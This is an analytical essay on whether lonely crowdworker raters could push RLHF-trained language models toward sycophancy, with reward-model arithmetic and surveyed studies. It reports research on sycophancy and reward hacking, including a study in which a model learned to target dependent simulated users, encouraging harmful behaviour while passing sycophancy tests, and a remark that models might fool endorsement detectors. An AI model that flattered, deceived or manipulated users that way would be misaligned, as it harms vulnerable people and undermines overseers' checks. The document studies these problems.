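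Kirk and colleagues collected most of the data needed to test the second link directly. Before the first conversation, participants completed an eight-question version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale and a questionnaire about their social connections. The researchers used these scores to measure whether the AI affected participants' social health, and found no noticeable effect from the friendly versions. They did not report whether lonelier participants liked the friendly versions more. They checked that their results held after adjusting for demographics and earlier attitudes to human-like AI, but this adjustment does not test whether those traits change the preference. The data are public, so other researchers could test whether loneliness affects the preference for friendly versions.

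### How large an effect the experiments could have missed

The published margins of error give a rough estimate of the smallest $m$ that each experiment could reliably detect. Researchers conventionally want at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, which requires the effect to be about 2.8 times its standard error. The table applies this rule to any trait measured on a continuous scale. The last column multiplies the result by 0.31, the middle estimate of how much lonelier crowdworkers are than the public.

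| Experiment and outcome | Average preference | Smallest reliably detectable $m$ | Effect on the average of a pool with $g = 0.31$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live conversations: quality (1 to 7) | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks: AI advice relative to close others (7-point scale) | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Kirk and colleagues, four weeks: likeability (0 to 100) | 5.4 | 2.9 | 0.9 |

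The figures for Ibrahim and colleagues assume four groups of equal size. Those for Cheng and colleagues do not include the correction for multiple tests, which would raise the smallest detectable $m$ to about 0.39. The row for Kirk and colleagues shows what a test of loneliness could detect if somebody ran it.

In the live conversations, then, a trait could have increased the preference for approval from 0.46 points in an average person to 0.74 in someone one standard deviation higher on that trait, and the researchers might well have missed it. That would be a substantial difference between two people. But because the average rater is only slightly lonelier than the average person, it would increase the whole pool's preference by only 0.09 points, about a fifth of the preference that people already share.

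The result for social ties leaves more room for the hypothesis. If network strength and loneliness correlate at 0.4 (ignoring the sign), a moderator effect of loneliness would appear only 0.4 times as large when measured through networks. The test could reliably detect the effect only if loneliness shifted the preference by at least about 1 point per standard deviation. In a pool with $g$ at 0.31, a shift of that size would add roughly 0.3 points, nearly as much as the average preference of 0.37. A 1-point effect would be surprising when the average preference is so much smaller, but this experiment can't exclude it.

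The effect could also be confined to very lonely people instead of growing steadily with loneliness. If only the loneliest sixth differed from everyone else, the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues could have reliably detected only a gap of about 0.75 points or more, even with a perfect measure of loneliness. With a gap of 0.75 points, the preference would be about 1.1 points among lonely people and 0.3 among the rest. Raising the lonely share of the pool from 17 to 25 per cent would add only 0.06 points to the average.

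All three teams recruited through Prolific, and one Canadian sample from the site had high rates of depression and social anxiety. In their longest experiments, two of the teams matched participants to the census by age, sex and ethnicity, but this does not make the participants typical in loneliness. If Prolific's participants are lonelier than the public, the average preferences in these experiments already include some of the effect the hypothesis predicts, and people who never join such sites may like validation somewhat less. But people who answer questions online for pay are probably more like paid raters than a random sample of the public would be.

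## How a minority of raters can shift the reward and the trained model

No experiment has yet shown that lonely raters prefer validating answers more strongly than other raters do. If they do, whether users would notice depends on how far those raters' choices shift the reward model and how much optimisation magnifies that shift. Simple formulas describe both steps for an idealised training run, so their results show only what could happen.

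### From a share of raters to a gap in reward

Let $p$ be the rate at which other raters pick the more validating of two answers, and let lonely raters pick it at the higher rate $p + d$. If lonely raters make a fraction $f$ of the comparisons, the whole pool picks the validating answer at the rate

$$\bar{p} = (1-f)\,p + f\,(p+d) = p + fd$$

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use this formula for temporary strain in raters, but it applies equally well to a lasting trait. Because $f$ is a fraction of comparisons, not of people, the raters who complete the most comparisons have the most influence.

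Collecting more data doesn't shrink $fd$. With 100 comparisons, the observed rate typically differs from the true rate by about 5 percentage points, which would hide a shift of 2 points. With 10,000 comparisons, the typical error is half a point, and the reward model learns the shift quite accurately.

A reward model that fits the pool exactly will give the validating answer a higher reward by

$$\Delta r = \ln \frac{\bar{p}}{1-\bar{p}}$$

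which is the Bradley-Terry formula solved for the difference in reward. Optimisation then multiplies the odds of a validating answer by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this means raising the raters' own odds to the tenth power.

As an illustration with invented rates, let lonely raters pick the validating answer 65 per cent of the time and other raters 55 per cent:

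| Lonely raters' share of comparisons | Pool picks the validating answer | Reward gap | Factor on the odds at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 0.20 | 7.4 |
| 20% | 57% | 0.28 | 17 |
| 40% | 59% | 0.36 | 38 |

Doubling the lonely share of raters from 20 to 40 per cent raises the overall preference for validating answers by only 2 points, from 57 to 59 per cent, but it widens the reward gap by 0.08 and makes the trained model's odds of giving a validating answer 2.3 times as high. The original 57 per cent preference has a larger effect, multiplying those odds 17-fold. Even with no lonely raters, the pool's preference would multiply them more than sevenfold.

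How much of this effect users would see depends on how often the starting model validates. If it validated half the time, training would raise the rate to 94 per cent with the less lonely pool and 97 per cent with the lonelier one, a difference few people would notice. If it validated only 5 per cent of the time, the rates would rise to 47 and 67 per cent. Extra lonely raters therefore matter most for answers that the starting model gives only rarely.

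The penalty weight matters even more. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that standard training reproduces the raters' split when the model starts out evenly divided and the penalty weight is 1, but not otherwise. With no penalty, a majority of 51 per cent is enough to make the ideal model give the majority's answer every time. They call the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse".

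A weight of 0.1 is not extreme. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used 0.1 with one training method and an initial weight of 0.01 with another. But real training runs usually stop well short of the ideal solution, and the effect of a given weight depends on the scale of the rewards.

The rough estimates of raters' loneliness suggest a smaller effect than the doubling in the table. If 25 per cent of raters are lonely, compared with 17 per cent of the general population, the odds of a validating answer rise 1.4-fold under the same assumptions. If 36 per cent are lonely, as in the high case, the odds rise 2.2-fold.

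The extra lonely raters would matter about as much as the existing preference only if the two groups differed greatly. Raising the lonely share from 20 to 40 per cent would have to raise the pool's rate of choosing the validating answer from 57 to 64 per cent, which requires lonely raters to choose it 85 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. The existing preference would then also come from the lonely raters, since the others would have no preference either way.

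A modest difference between the groups could still change which answer the pool favours when it is almost evenly split. Suppose lonely raters pick an especially effusive answer 60 per cent of the time and other raters pick it 47 per cent of the time. If 20 per cent of raters are lonely, the pool picks it 49.6 per cent of the time, and optimisation makes it slightly rarer. If 40 per cent are lonely, the pool picks it 52.2 per cent of the time, and a model that started out giving it half the time would end up giving it 71 per cent of the time. Yu and Rau found that trust falls when validation goes too far, so these near-ties are most likely around the point where most people begin to find an answer too flattering.

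The effect also depends on how the developer combines judgments. If five raters judged every pair and the developer kept only the majority's choice, the 57 and 59 per cent in the example would become 63 and 67 per cent. This would nearly double both the reward gap and the part of it due to the extra lonely raters.

### What correlation among raters changes

Raters who work for the same vendor, live in the same region and read the same instructions may make similar choices. A thousand of them then carry less information than a thousand unrelated people. Statisticians measure the loss with the Kish design effect:

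$$D = 1 + (n-1)\rho$$

Here $n$ is the number of judgments in each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between judgments in the same cluster. Dividing the total number of judgments by $D$ gives the effective sample size. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 contribute one judgment each. With a correlation of 0.1, $D$ is 20.9 and the 1,000 judgments are equivalent to only about 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured the real correlation among raters.

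The average shift $fd$ stays the same whatever the correlation, but random error grows as the correlation rises. With 1,000 independent judgments, the pool's rate would typically be off by 1.6 points, and with 48 by about 7. A developer trains on one particular pool, and the model picks up that pool's chance leaning as readily as a systematic one. The chance leaning could just as easily be towards brisk answers as towards comforting ones.

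The same arithmetic applies to repeated judgments by one person. If 40 raters made 1,000 comparisons each, and each rater's choices correlated with one another at 0.1, the 40,000 comparisons would provide about as much information as 400 independent ones. More comparisons from the same 40 people would hardly raise that number. The typical error would be about 2.5 points, slightly more than the 2-point shift in the worked example.

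Correlation between raters' leanings also makes the problem harder to spot, because vendors often check quality by seeing whether raters agree with one another, and raters who share a leaning will pass that check.

### How optimisation amplifies sycophancy

The worked example has only two answers. A real model can give countless ones, and the rewards of those that side with the user overlap with the rewards of those that don't. Shapira and colleagues analysed this general case for prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. At the ideal solution, the change in the share of endorsing answers is

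$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{start}}\!\left(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

with every term on the right computed over the answers that the starting model would give. (Their own $\beta$ is the inverse of the penalty weight used here.) Sycophancy rises exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among endorsing answers than among correcting ones.

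If a fraction $q$ of the starting model's answers endorse the belief, the change also contains the factor $q(1-q)$. When the starting model almost always states a fact correctly, whatever the user thinks, $q$ is near zero and training barely changes its answers. On a question such as who was wrong about a birthday dinner, the starting model is more likely to give answers of both kinds, so a biased reward can have a larger effect.

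Comparing the average rewards of the two kinds of answer is enough to predict which will become more common when optimisation is weak, but when it is strong, a few exceptional answers can dominate because the exponential magnifies high rewards. Suppose that every correcting answer has a reward of 0.2, while nine in ten endorsing answers get 0 and one in ten, which is unusually comforting, gets 1. The average reward for endorsing answers is then 0.1. Starting from an even split, training with a penalty weight of 1 lowers the share of endorsing answers to 49 per cent, while a weight of 0.1 raises it to more than 99 per cent. If lonely raters especially liked one rare kind of comforting answer, comparing average rewards might not reveal the danger.

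Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward back to the raters' choices. Only comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correcting one can create a gap in average reward between the two kinds of answer. For each such pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsing answer, then average over all such pairs. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, endorsing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when this average is positive.

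Averaging log-odds can give a different result from counting wins. If raters chose the endorsing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 2 per cent of the time in the tenth, it would win 54 per cent of comparisons overall. The average log-odds would still be slightly negative, because the near-unanimous rejection in the tenth pair outweighs the mild approval in the other nine. A mild preference for comfort among lonely raters might therefore have little effect if all raters firmly reject the worst flattery.

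Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour an answer that endorses a belief because it feels more supportive, even if they don't share the belief, or because they do share it. Based on the second possibility, they conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. This is untested, but it is another reason to expect more bias from users who rate their own conversations than from paid workers who rate other people's. Loneliness would more plausibly affect ratings through the first possibility, the feeling of support.

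The researchers tested how often public reward models favour answers that endorse a user's mistaken belief. They added such beliefs to factual questions, generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt, and scored the answers with the models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured endorsement and less sycophantic on the others. This supports the link from reward to behaviour, at least for questions with a correct answer.

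Their proposed correction subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ among endorsing and correcting answers. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction yields the model closest to the one ordinary training would produce, among all models no more sycophantic than the starting one. If the validating answer in the worked example endorsed a false belief, $\lambda$ would be 0.28 for the pool with 20 per cent lonely raters and 0.36 for the pool with 40 per cent. The developer would not need to know who was lonely, and the correction would cancel both the general preference and the lonely raters' contribution.

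The correction depends on a reliable detector of endorsement, and a model under optimisation pressure may learn to fool the detector with selective framing or soft agreement. It also doesn't remove any sycophancy the starting model already had. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the correction, though they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. Applying the correction to personal conflicts is also difficult because somebody has to decide when the user's view is false.

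### Differences the reward model cannot see

Loneliness is an example of hidden context, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define in *Distributional Preference Learning* as anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model as input. They prove that when hidden context is present, standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others.

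The rule can favour a minority's choice in a roundabout way. Suppose that a user's message has three possible answers. Lonely raters rank the effusive one first, the kind one second and the brisk one last. Other raters rank the kind one first, the brisk one second and the effusive one last. If raters compare every pair equally often, the answers win this share of their comparisons:

| Answer | 20% lonely raters | 40% lonely raters |
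|---|---|---|
| Kind | 90% | 80% |
| Brisk | 40% | 30% |
| Effusive | 20% | 40% |

With 40 per cent lonely raters, the effusive answer earns a higher reward than the brisk one, although 60 per cent of raters would choose the brisk one in a direct comparison. The brisk answer earns less because every rater prefers the kind answer to it. The order reverses once lonely raters make up more than a third of the pool, which is close to the high estimate of 36 per cent. The kind answer still ranks first in both pools, so the reversal would matter mainly for how often the model gives its second-best answers.

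Comparisons also don't record how strongly each rater prefers one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer answers about something other than Pell Grants, which are American aid for low-income students. The few poorer students need the information badly, but their choices count the same as anyone else's, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit to users from comparisons alone.

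This limits how far lonely raters could shift the reward. In the worked example, lonely raters who make 20 per cent of the comparisons could raise the pool's rate of choosing the validating answer to 64 per cent at most, even if they chose it every time. It also means that preference training could serve lonely users poorly. If most raters mildly preferred brisk answers and a lonely minority strongly needed gentle ones, the model would become brisk.

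Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single number. The range is wide where raters seem to follow different standards. They tested the model on Anthropic data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, differences between the answers accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the model learned from the helpfulness data alone, 77 per cent for harmlessness alone, and 53 per cent for the two combined. The method thus detected the mixture without information about which raters had which instructions. A 10-point difference between lonely and other raters would be a much weaker signal than two conflicting sets of instructions, and the method would not identify loneliness as the cause.

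### Small groups and real models

Zhang and colleagues found evidence, in experiments on formatting, that a little biased data can tilt a reward model. They took a training set and removed every comparison that contained a bulleted or numbered list. They then added comparisons between two versions of the same answer, with and without a list, and always marked the version with the list as better. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 other pairs that differed only in the list.

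Without biased data, the reward model scored the list version higher in 51 per cent of pairs. Adding 0.14 per cent of biased data raised this to 71.5 per cent, and adding 0.7 per cent raised it to 77.5 per cent. For bold type, adding 0.7 per cent raised the figure from 57.5 to 88 per cent. Language models trained with the biased reward models used more lists and bold type, especially when the reward models repeatedly scored their newest answers during training.

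This result is consistent with the formula $fd$, by which biased examples making up 0.7 per cent of the data could shift the average by less than a point, because the researchers had deleted all other evidence about lists. The biased examples were therefore 100 per cent of the comparisons that could teach the model whether lists are good. We can also learn little from the figures about the size of the reward gap, because a reward model that scored lists only slightly higher in every pair would still show a 100 per cent win rate.

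The relevant $f$ is therefore the share of comparisons made by lonely raters, counting only those between a validating answer and a less validating one on a given kind of prompt. Other raters judge such pairs too, so 1 per cent of lonely raters could not have the effect that 1 per cent of list data had. The formatting result would be comparable only if lonely people supplied nearly all the feedback on some topic, such as late-night conversations about having nobody to call.

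Differences between real groups of raters can carry over into the models trained on their ratings. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 American and German participants rate answers to prompts on gender-related topics. They then trained seven language models separately on different groups' ratings, using equal amounts of data from each group. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was similar. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's.

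These figures compare pools made up entirely of one group or the other. If the effect grew in proportion to a group's share, raising that share by 20 percentage points would move emotional awareness by about 1 point. Loneliness might have a larger or smaller effect than politics or race, but this is the closest available guide to the combined effect of the third and fourth links.

Conservative and Black participants tended to see more emotional awareness in the answers than liberal and White participants did, yet the models trained on their ratings showed less of it. Ratings from people who find most answers caring may do little to make a model more caring. If a low social baseline has the same effect, isolated raters would make a model cooler, contrary to the loneliness hypothesis.

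Training a model on a group's opinions can also change how validating it is, even if the group's members have no special preference for comforting replies. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained four models on the most common survey answers of 13 American groups, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. They then had the models respond to 200 Reddit posts by people other users had judged to be in the wrong. Models trained on Democrats' opinions became more validating on average, while those trained on Republicans' opinions became less so. Marital status, the characteristic closest to loneliness, had a weaker effect.

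Validation didn't rise and fall with other forms of sycophancy. The models trained on Democrats' opinions affirmed the poster more warmly but were less willing to accept the poster's account of the conflict. The researchers suspect that some shifts reflect moral views the models learned, such as views about family obligations. If lonely raters held distinctive views about what friends owe each other, those views could change a model's verdicts even if the raters didn't crave reassurance. Each model was trained only once per group, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

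### Where the simple model fails

The derivation treats $d$ as a single number, but lonely raters may differ from others only on personal prompts. In the analysis of ChatGPT conversations cited earlier, 1.9 per cent of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. If a training set had the same share of personal prompts, a 2-point shift on those prompts would move the overall average by only about 0.04 points. But a reward model's scores depend on the prompt, so it can learn the full 2-point shift on personal prompts. An assistant could then be biased in the conversations where validation matters most, while its overall statistics looked normal.

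A narrow effect also leaves less data to learn from. Among 100,000 comparisons, about 1,900 would be personal, and chance alone would typically move the pool's rate on them by about 1.1 points, so a 2-point shift would be hard to distinguish from noise. The reward model would also generalize from other prompts, which could dilute the lonely raters' influence or spread it to topics where they had no distinctive preference.

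Feedback from users violates the averaging assumption more severely, because the model can pick up clues about the person who will rate its answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users told the model about a harmful temptation such as drug use. A small minority, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, rewarded the model for encouraging it, while the other users rewarded sound advice.

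Even when the minority was only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while advising everyone else appropriately. Its scores on standard sycophancy tests did not change. The minority had this influence because they supplied nearly all the feedback in conversations that contained the clues identifying them, so $f$ was close to 1 within those conversations. Applied to all users together, the formula $fd$ would have predicted almost no influence from 2 per cent of them.

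Language models simulated all the users, and the researchers designed the minority to be easy to exploit, so the result shows what can happen, but not how often. It does suggest that, unlike in the loneliness hypothesis, a model trained on users' feedback could become more validating only towards lonely people, if their messages reveal that they are lonely. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid worker who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what works on average across those workers. Workers who write their own prompts are an exception.

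The exponential formula for the odds also depends on the training algorithm. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) analysed group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek used for its reasoning models. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the answers differ only in whether they validate the user, the division cancels the size of the reward gap, so a gap of 0.28 has the same effect as one of 0.36. The size of the gap matters again when the answers also differ in accuracy, length or other qualities that the reward model scores.

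With groups of two answers, training depends on which answer scores higher, not on the size of the gap. If extra lonely raters raised the share of the pool preferring one answer from 57 to 59 per cent, training on that pair would not change, but a rise from 49 to 51 per cent would reverse its direction.

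## What preference datasets and trained models show about validation

If the loneliness hypothesis is right, raters should tend to choose the more validating answer in the comparisons that developers collect, and pools with more lonely raters should do so more strongly. Several teams have found the first pattern, though it is fairly weak. Nobody has tested the second, but a recent study of three rater pools gives some idea of how much pools can differ.

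### Crowdworkers' choices in 2022

The first evidence came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons made by crowdworkers whom Anthropic hired in 2022. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from the dataset and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen.

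Agreement with the user's stated or implied views was consistently among the best predictors of which response was preferred, though not always the best. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred, other things being equal. No feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. A response with a feature at that limit would win 56 per cent of otherwise even comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24.

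This analysis can't separate sycophancy from deserved agreement. In another experiment, the researchers used 266 common misconceptions, so agreeing with the user was always wrong. For each misconception, they prepared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user, a bare correction, and a correction that explained the mistake.

The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the answer that agreed with a user's misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

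These crowdworkers were judging answers to someone else's mistake and could not look anything up. When they chose the answer that agreed with the mistake, it had probably misled them rather than comforted them. Raters who do not know the facts can therefore teach a model sycophancy even if they are not lonely.

Sharma and colleagues also tracked sycophancy while Anthropic optimised Claude 2 against its reward model. The model increasingly gave kinder feedback on work that the user claimed to like, and more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But it was already sycophantic before this stage, so its earlier training had probably contributed. The optimisation method also mattered. When the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated the user's mistake less often.

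### Validation in personal advice

The Stanford group that ran the experiments on personal conflicts has also examined raters' choices on requests for personal advice, where loneliness should matter most. Their paper *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a method for checking answers for behaviours that protect a user's self-image. These include emotional validation (reassurance and empathy without criticism), hedged and indirect language, and acceptance of questionable assumptions in the user's message.

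In 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets, the preferred answers contained significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones. They were no more likely to accept the user's assumptions or to recommend coping with a situation instead of changing it.

About two thirds of these requests came from PRISM, whose participants rated replies to their own messages, so many of the raters were judging comfort meant for them. Another 99 came from UltraFeedback, where an AI judge rated the replies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) describe the differences in a later, four-dataset version of the ELEPHANT study as significant but small.

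The differences between finished models and people are much larger. On another set of advice questions, eight models on average offered emotional validation in 76 per cent of their answers and accepted the user's assumptions in 90 per cent, compared with 22 and 60 per cent for people. Raters' choices don't seem to explain why models accept assumptions more often, since the preferred answers in the datasets were no more likely to accept them than the rejected ones.

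### Three rater pools compared

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a team at Meta, published the most detailed comparison of rater pools in October 2026. They studied three datasets:

- In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves.
- In Chatbot Arena, a public website for ranking models, users vote between two answers to their messages, usually from different models.
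- In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries choose among four answers. Its creators designed it to study differences in values.

The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, which left 41,783 graded examples. An AI grader judged how well the evidence supported each claim, then placed each answer on a seven-step scale of agreeability, from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. On 299 test cases, the grader's labels matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92 per cent of the time.

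They turned each four-way choice into pairs and measured how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other. The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. The last column leaves out ties.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | More agreeable, without ties |
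|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

HH-RLHF has a larger gap than Chatbot Arena only because it has fewer ties. When two answers differed in agreeability, raters in both datasets chose the more agreeable one about 59 per cent of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.36, compared with 0.10 for Community Alignment. These figures don't isolate the effect of agreeability, because the more agreeable answer may also have been longer or more accurate.

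Two other AI graders also found positive gaps in all three datasets, and Community Alignment's was always the smallest. But the graders often disagreed about which answer in a pair was more agreeable (Cohen's kappa of 0.29 to 0.41).

Much of the preference for agreeable answers is harmless, because users are often right. Preferred answers were only slightly more likely to agree when they shouldn't have, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They were also less likely to challenge a user who was right, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively, so some of the apparent preference for agreement is a reasonable dislike of unwarranted criticism.

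The results differ more when separated by the kind of claim:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or other people | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or other people | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

The third row is the most worrying. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the more agreeable answer won far more often than it lost, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the researchers included any category with more than 100 comparisons, and with 100 comparisons, chance alone could move a gap by roughly 15 points in either direction.

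The gap also varied with the user's attitude. On valid claims in Chatbot Arena, it was 21.8 points when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 13.4 when the user seemed open to it. HH-RLHF and Community Alignment showed the same tendency. Chatbot Arena's voters usually judge answers to their own messages, so defensive users may be rewarding answers that don't challenge them. A wary, lonely rater would do this, but so would anyone looking for confirmation.

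### Why the pools may differ

HH-RLHF's raters chose agreeable answers more often than Community Alignment's annotators did, which fits the loneliness hypothesis. Anthropic hired the HH-RLHF raters largely from Mechanical Turk, where surveys have found high rates of depression. But nobody measured loneliness in any of the rater pools, and the pools differed in many other ways.

The raters had different tasks. HH-RLHF's raters were asked to pick the more helpful answer, while Chatbot Arena's voters could pick whichever they preferred. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's annotators may have judged with values more explicitly in mind. The answers differed too. Two answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, so an agreeable answer may win because a better model wrote it.

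About 37 per cent of the Community Alignment examples contained a claim about what the user is like, compared with 13 per cent in HH-RLHF and 10 per cent in Chatbot Arena. Community Alignment had the most personal material of the three datasets but the weakest preference for agreement. If raters were choosing responses for comfort, one would expect it to have the strongest, unless its annotators were much less lonely than the other raters.

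Language doesn't explain the difference, because the gap in Community Alignment's English conversations was only 0.7 points. Nationality may not explain it either. Among the American annotators, the gap was +10.1 points on invalid factual claims and −14.2 on contested claims about the user.

The gap also changed differently in the two datasets as the stakes for the user increased. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, it rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Differences in instructions or subject matter could produce these opposite trends, but a difference in average loneliness would not obviously do so.

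Loneliness would also need an implausibly strong effect to explain the whole difference between pools. The earlier estimates put the lonely share of a rater pool between 17 and 36 per cent. Even if HH-RLHF was at the top of that range and Community Alignment at the bottom, lonely raters would have to choose the more agreeable answer 33 percentage points more often than other raters to produce the 6.3-point difference in how often the two pools chose it (ignoring ties). If lonely raters chose it 10 points more often, as the earlier worked example assumed, loneliness would account for only 1.9 of the 6.3 points.

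The data are compatible with a contribution of that size. It might be larger on personal topics, but it can't be separated from the effects of the task and the prompts using the published figures. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also didn't train models on the three sets of choices, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the difference would appear in the responses users get.

### AI judges that choose flattery more often than people do

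AI judges, which now supply some of the comparisons, may be more receptive to flattery than human raters. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) generated 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. They produced two versions of each answer, one rewritten to agree excessively with the user. Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose the sycophantic version about half the time. Three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

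The human judges came from Prolific and had passed its test for AI work, so they probably resemble paid raters more closely than most experimental participants do. Unlike the people in the experiments with approving and critical chatbots, they showed no general liking for flattery. The flattery may have been too obvious, since one example praises the user's "insightful question" about exercise. The judges were also reading a stranger's question rather than being told that they were right themselves.

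A developer who replaced such people with these AI judges could therefore get a more sycophantic model even with no lonely raters involved. The experiment doesn't show whether the AI judges learned their preferences from earlier human raters.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested four reward models trained on a large public collection of comparisons. The models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6 per cent of pairs. Two judges choosing at random would disagree on 50 per cent.

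The team then tried to correct the reward models by retraining them. They took existing comparisons in which neither answer had a particular fault, such as vagueness or sycophancy. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add the fault, and the researchers marked the preferred answer as better than the rewrite. Across five faults, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon.

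For sycophancy, however, disagreement rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent. The reward models already chose flattery less often than people did, and retraining widened the gap. Developers who assume that their raters have taught a model to flatter could make the same mistake if they don't first measure how far its preferences differ from people's.

### Warmth by instruction and design

AI judges often grade answers using a rubric, which is a set of written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether kind-sounding criteria can teach a model to agree with users. They selected 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, because an AI judge that prioritised them tended to pick sycophantic answers. For each value, a language model wrote one rubric that promoted it and another that promoted its opposite.

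The instructions for writing the rubrics didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the resulting rubrics came close to prescribing it. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers used each of the 40 rubrics to train a copy of a small Llama model with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, against 36.9 per cent for those trained on the opposites. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 points. It had been 0.3 points after ten steps.

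The average difference of 3 points is small, and the researchers had chosen values that were likely to produce a difference. Values picked at random had effects in both directions. Still, the rewards used no human comparisons, so the extra agreement came entirely from the wording of the criteria.

Companies also make their assistants warm on purpose. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, note that OpenAI trains its models to be empathetic and engaging, and that Anthropic wants its own to maintain a warm relationship with users. The companion services Replika and Character.ai build theirs for friendship and romance. A friendly assistant may therefore reflect its developer's wishes more than its raters' tastes.

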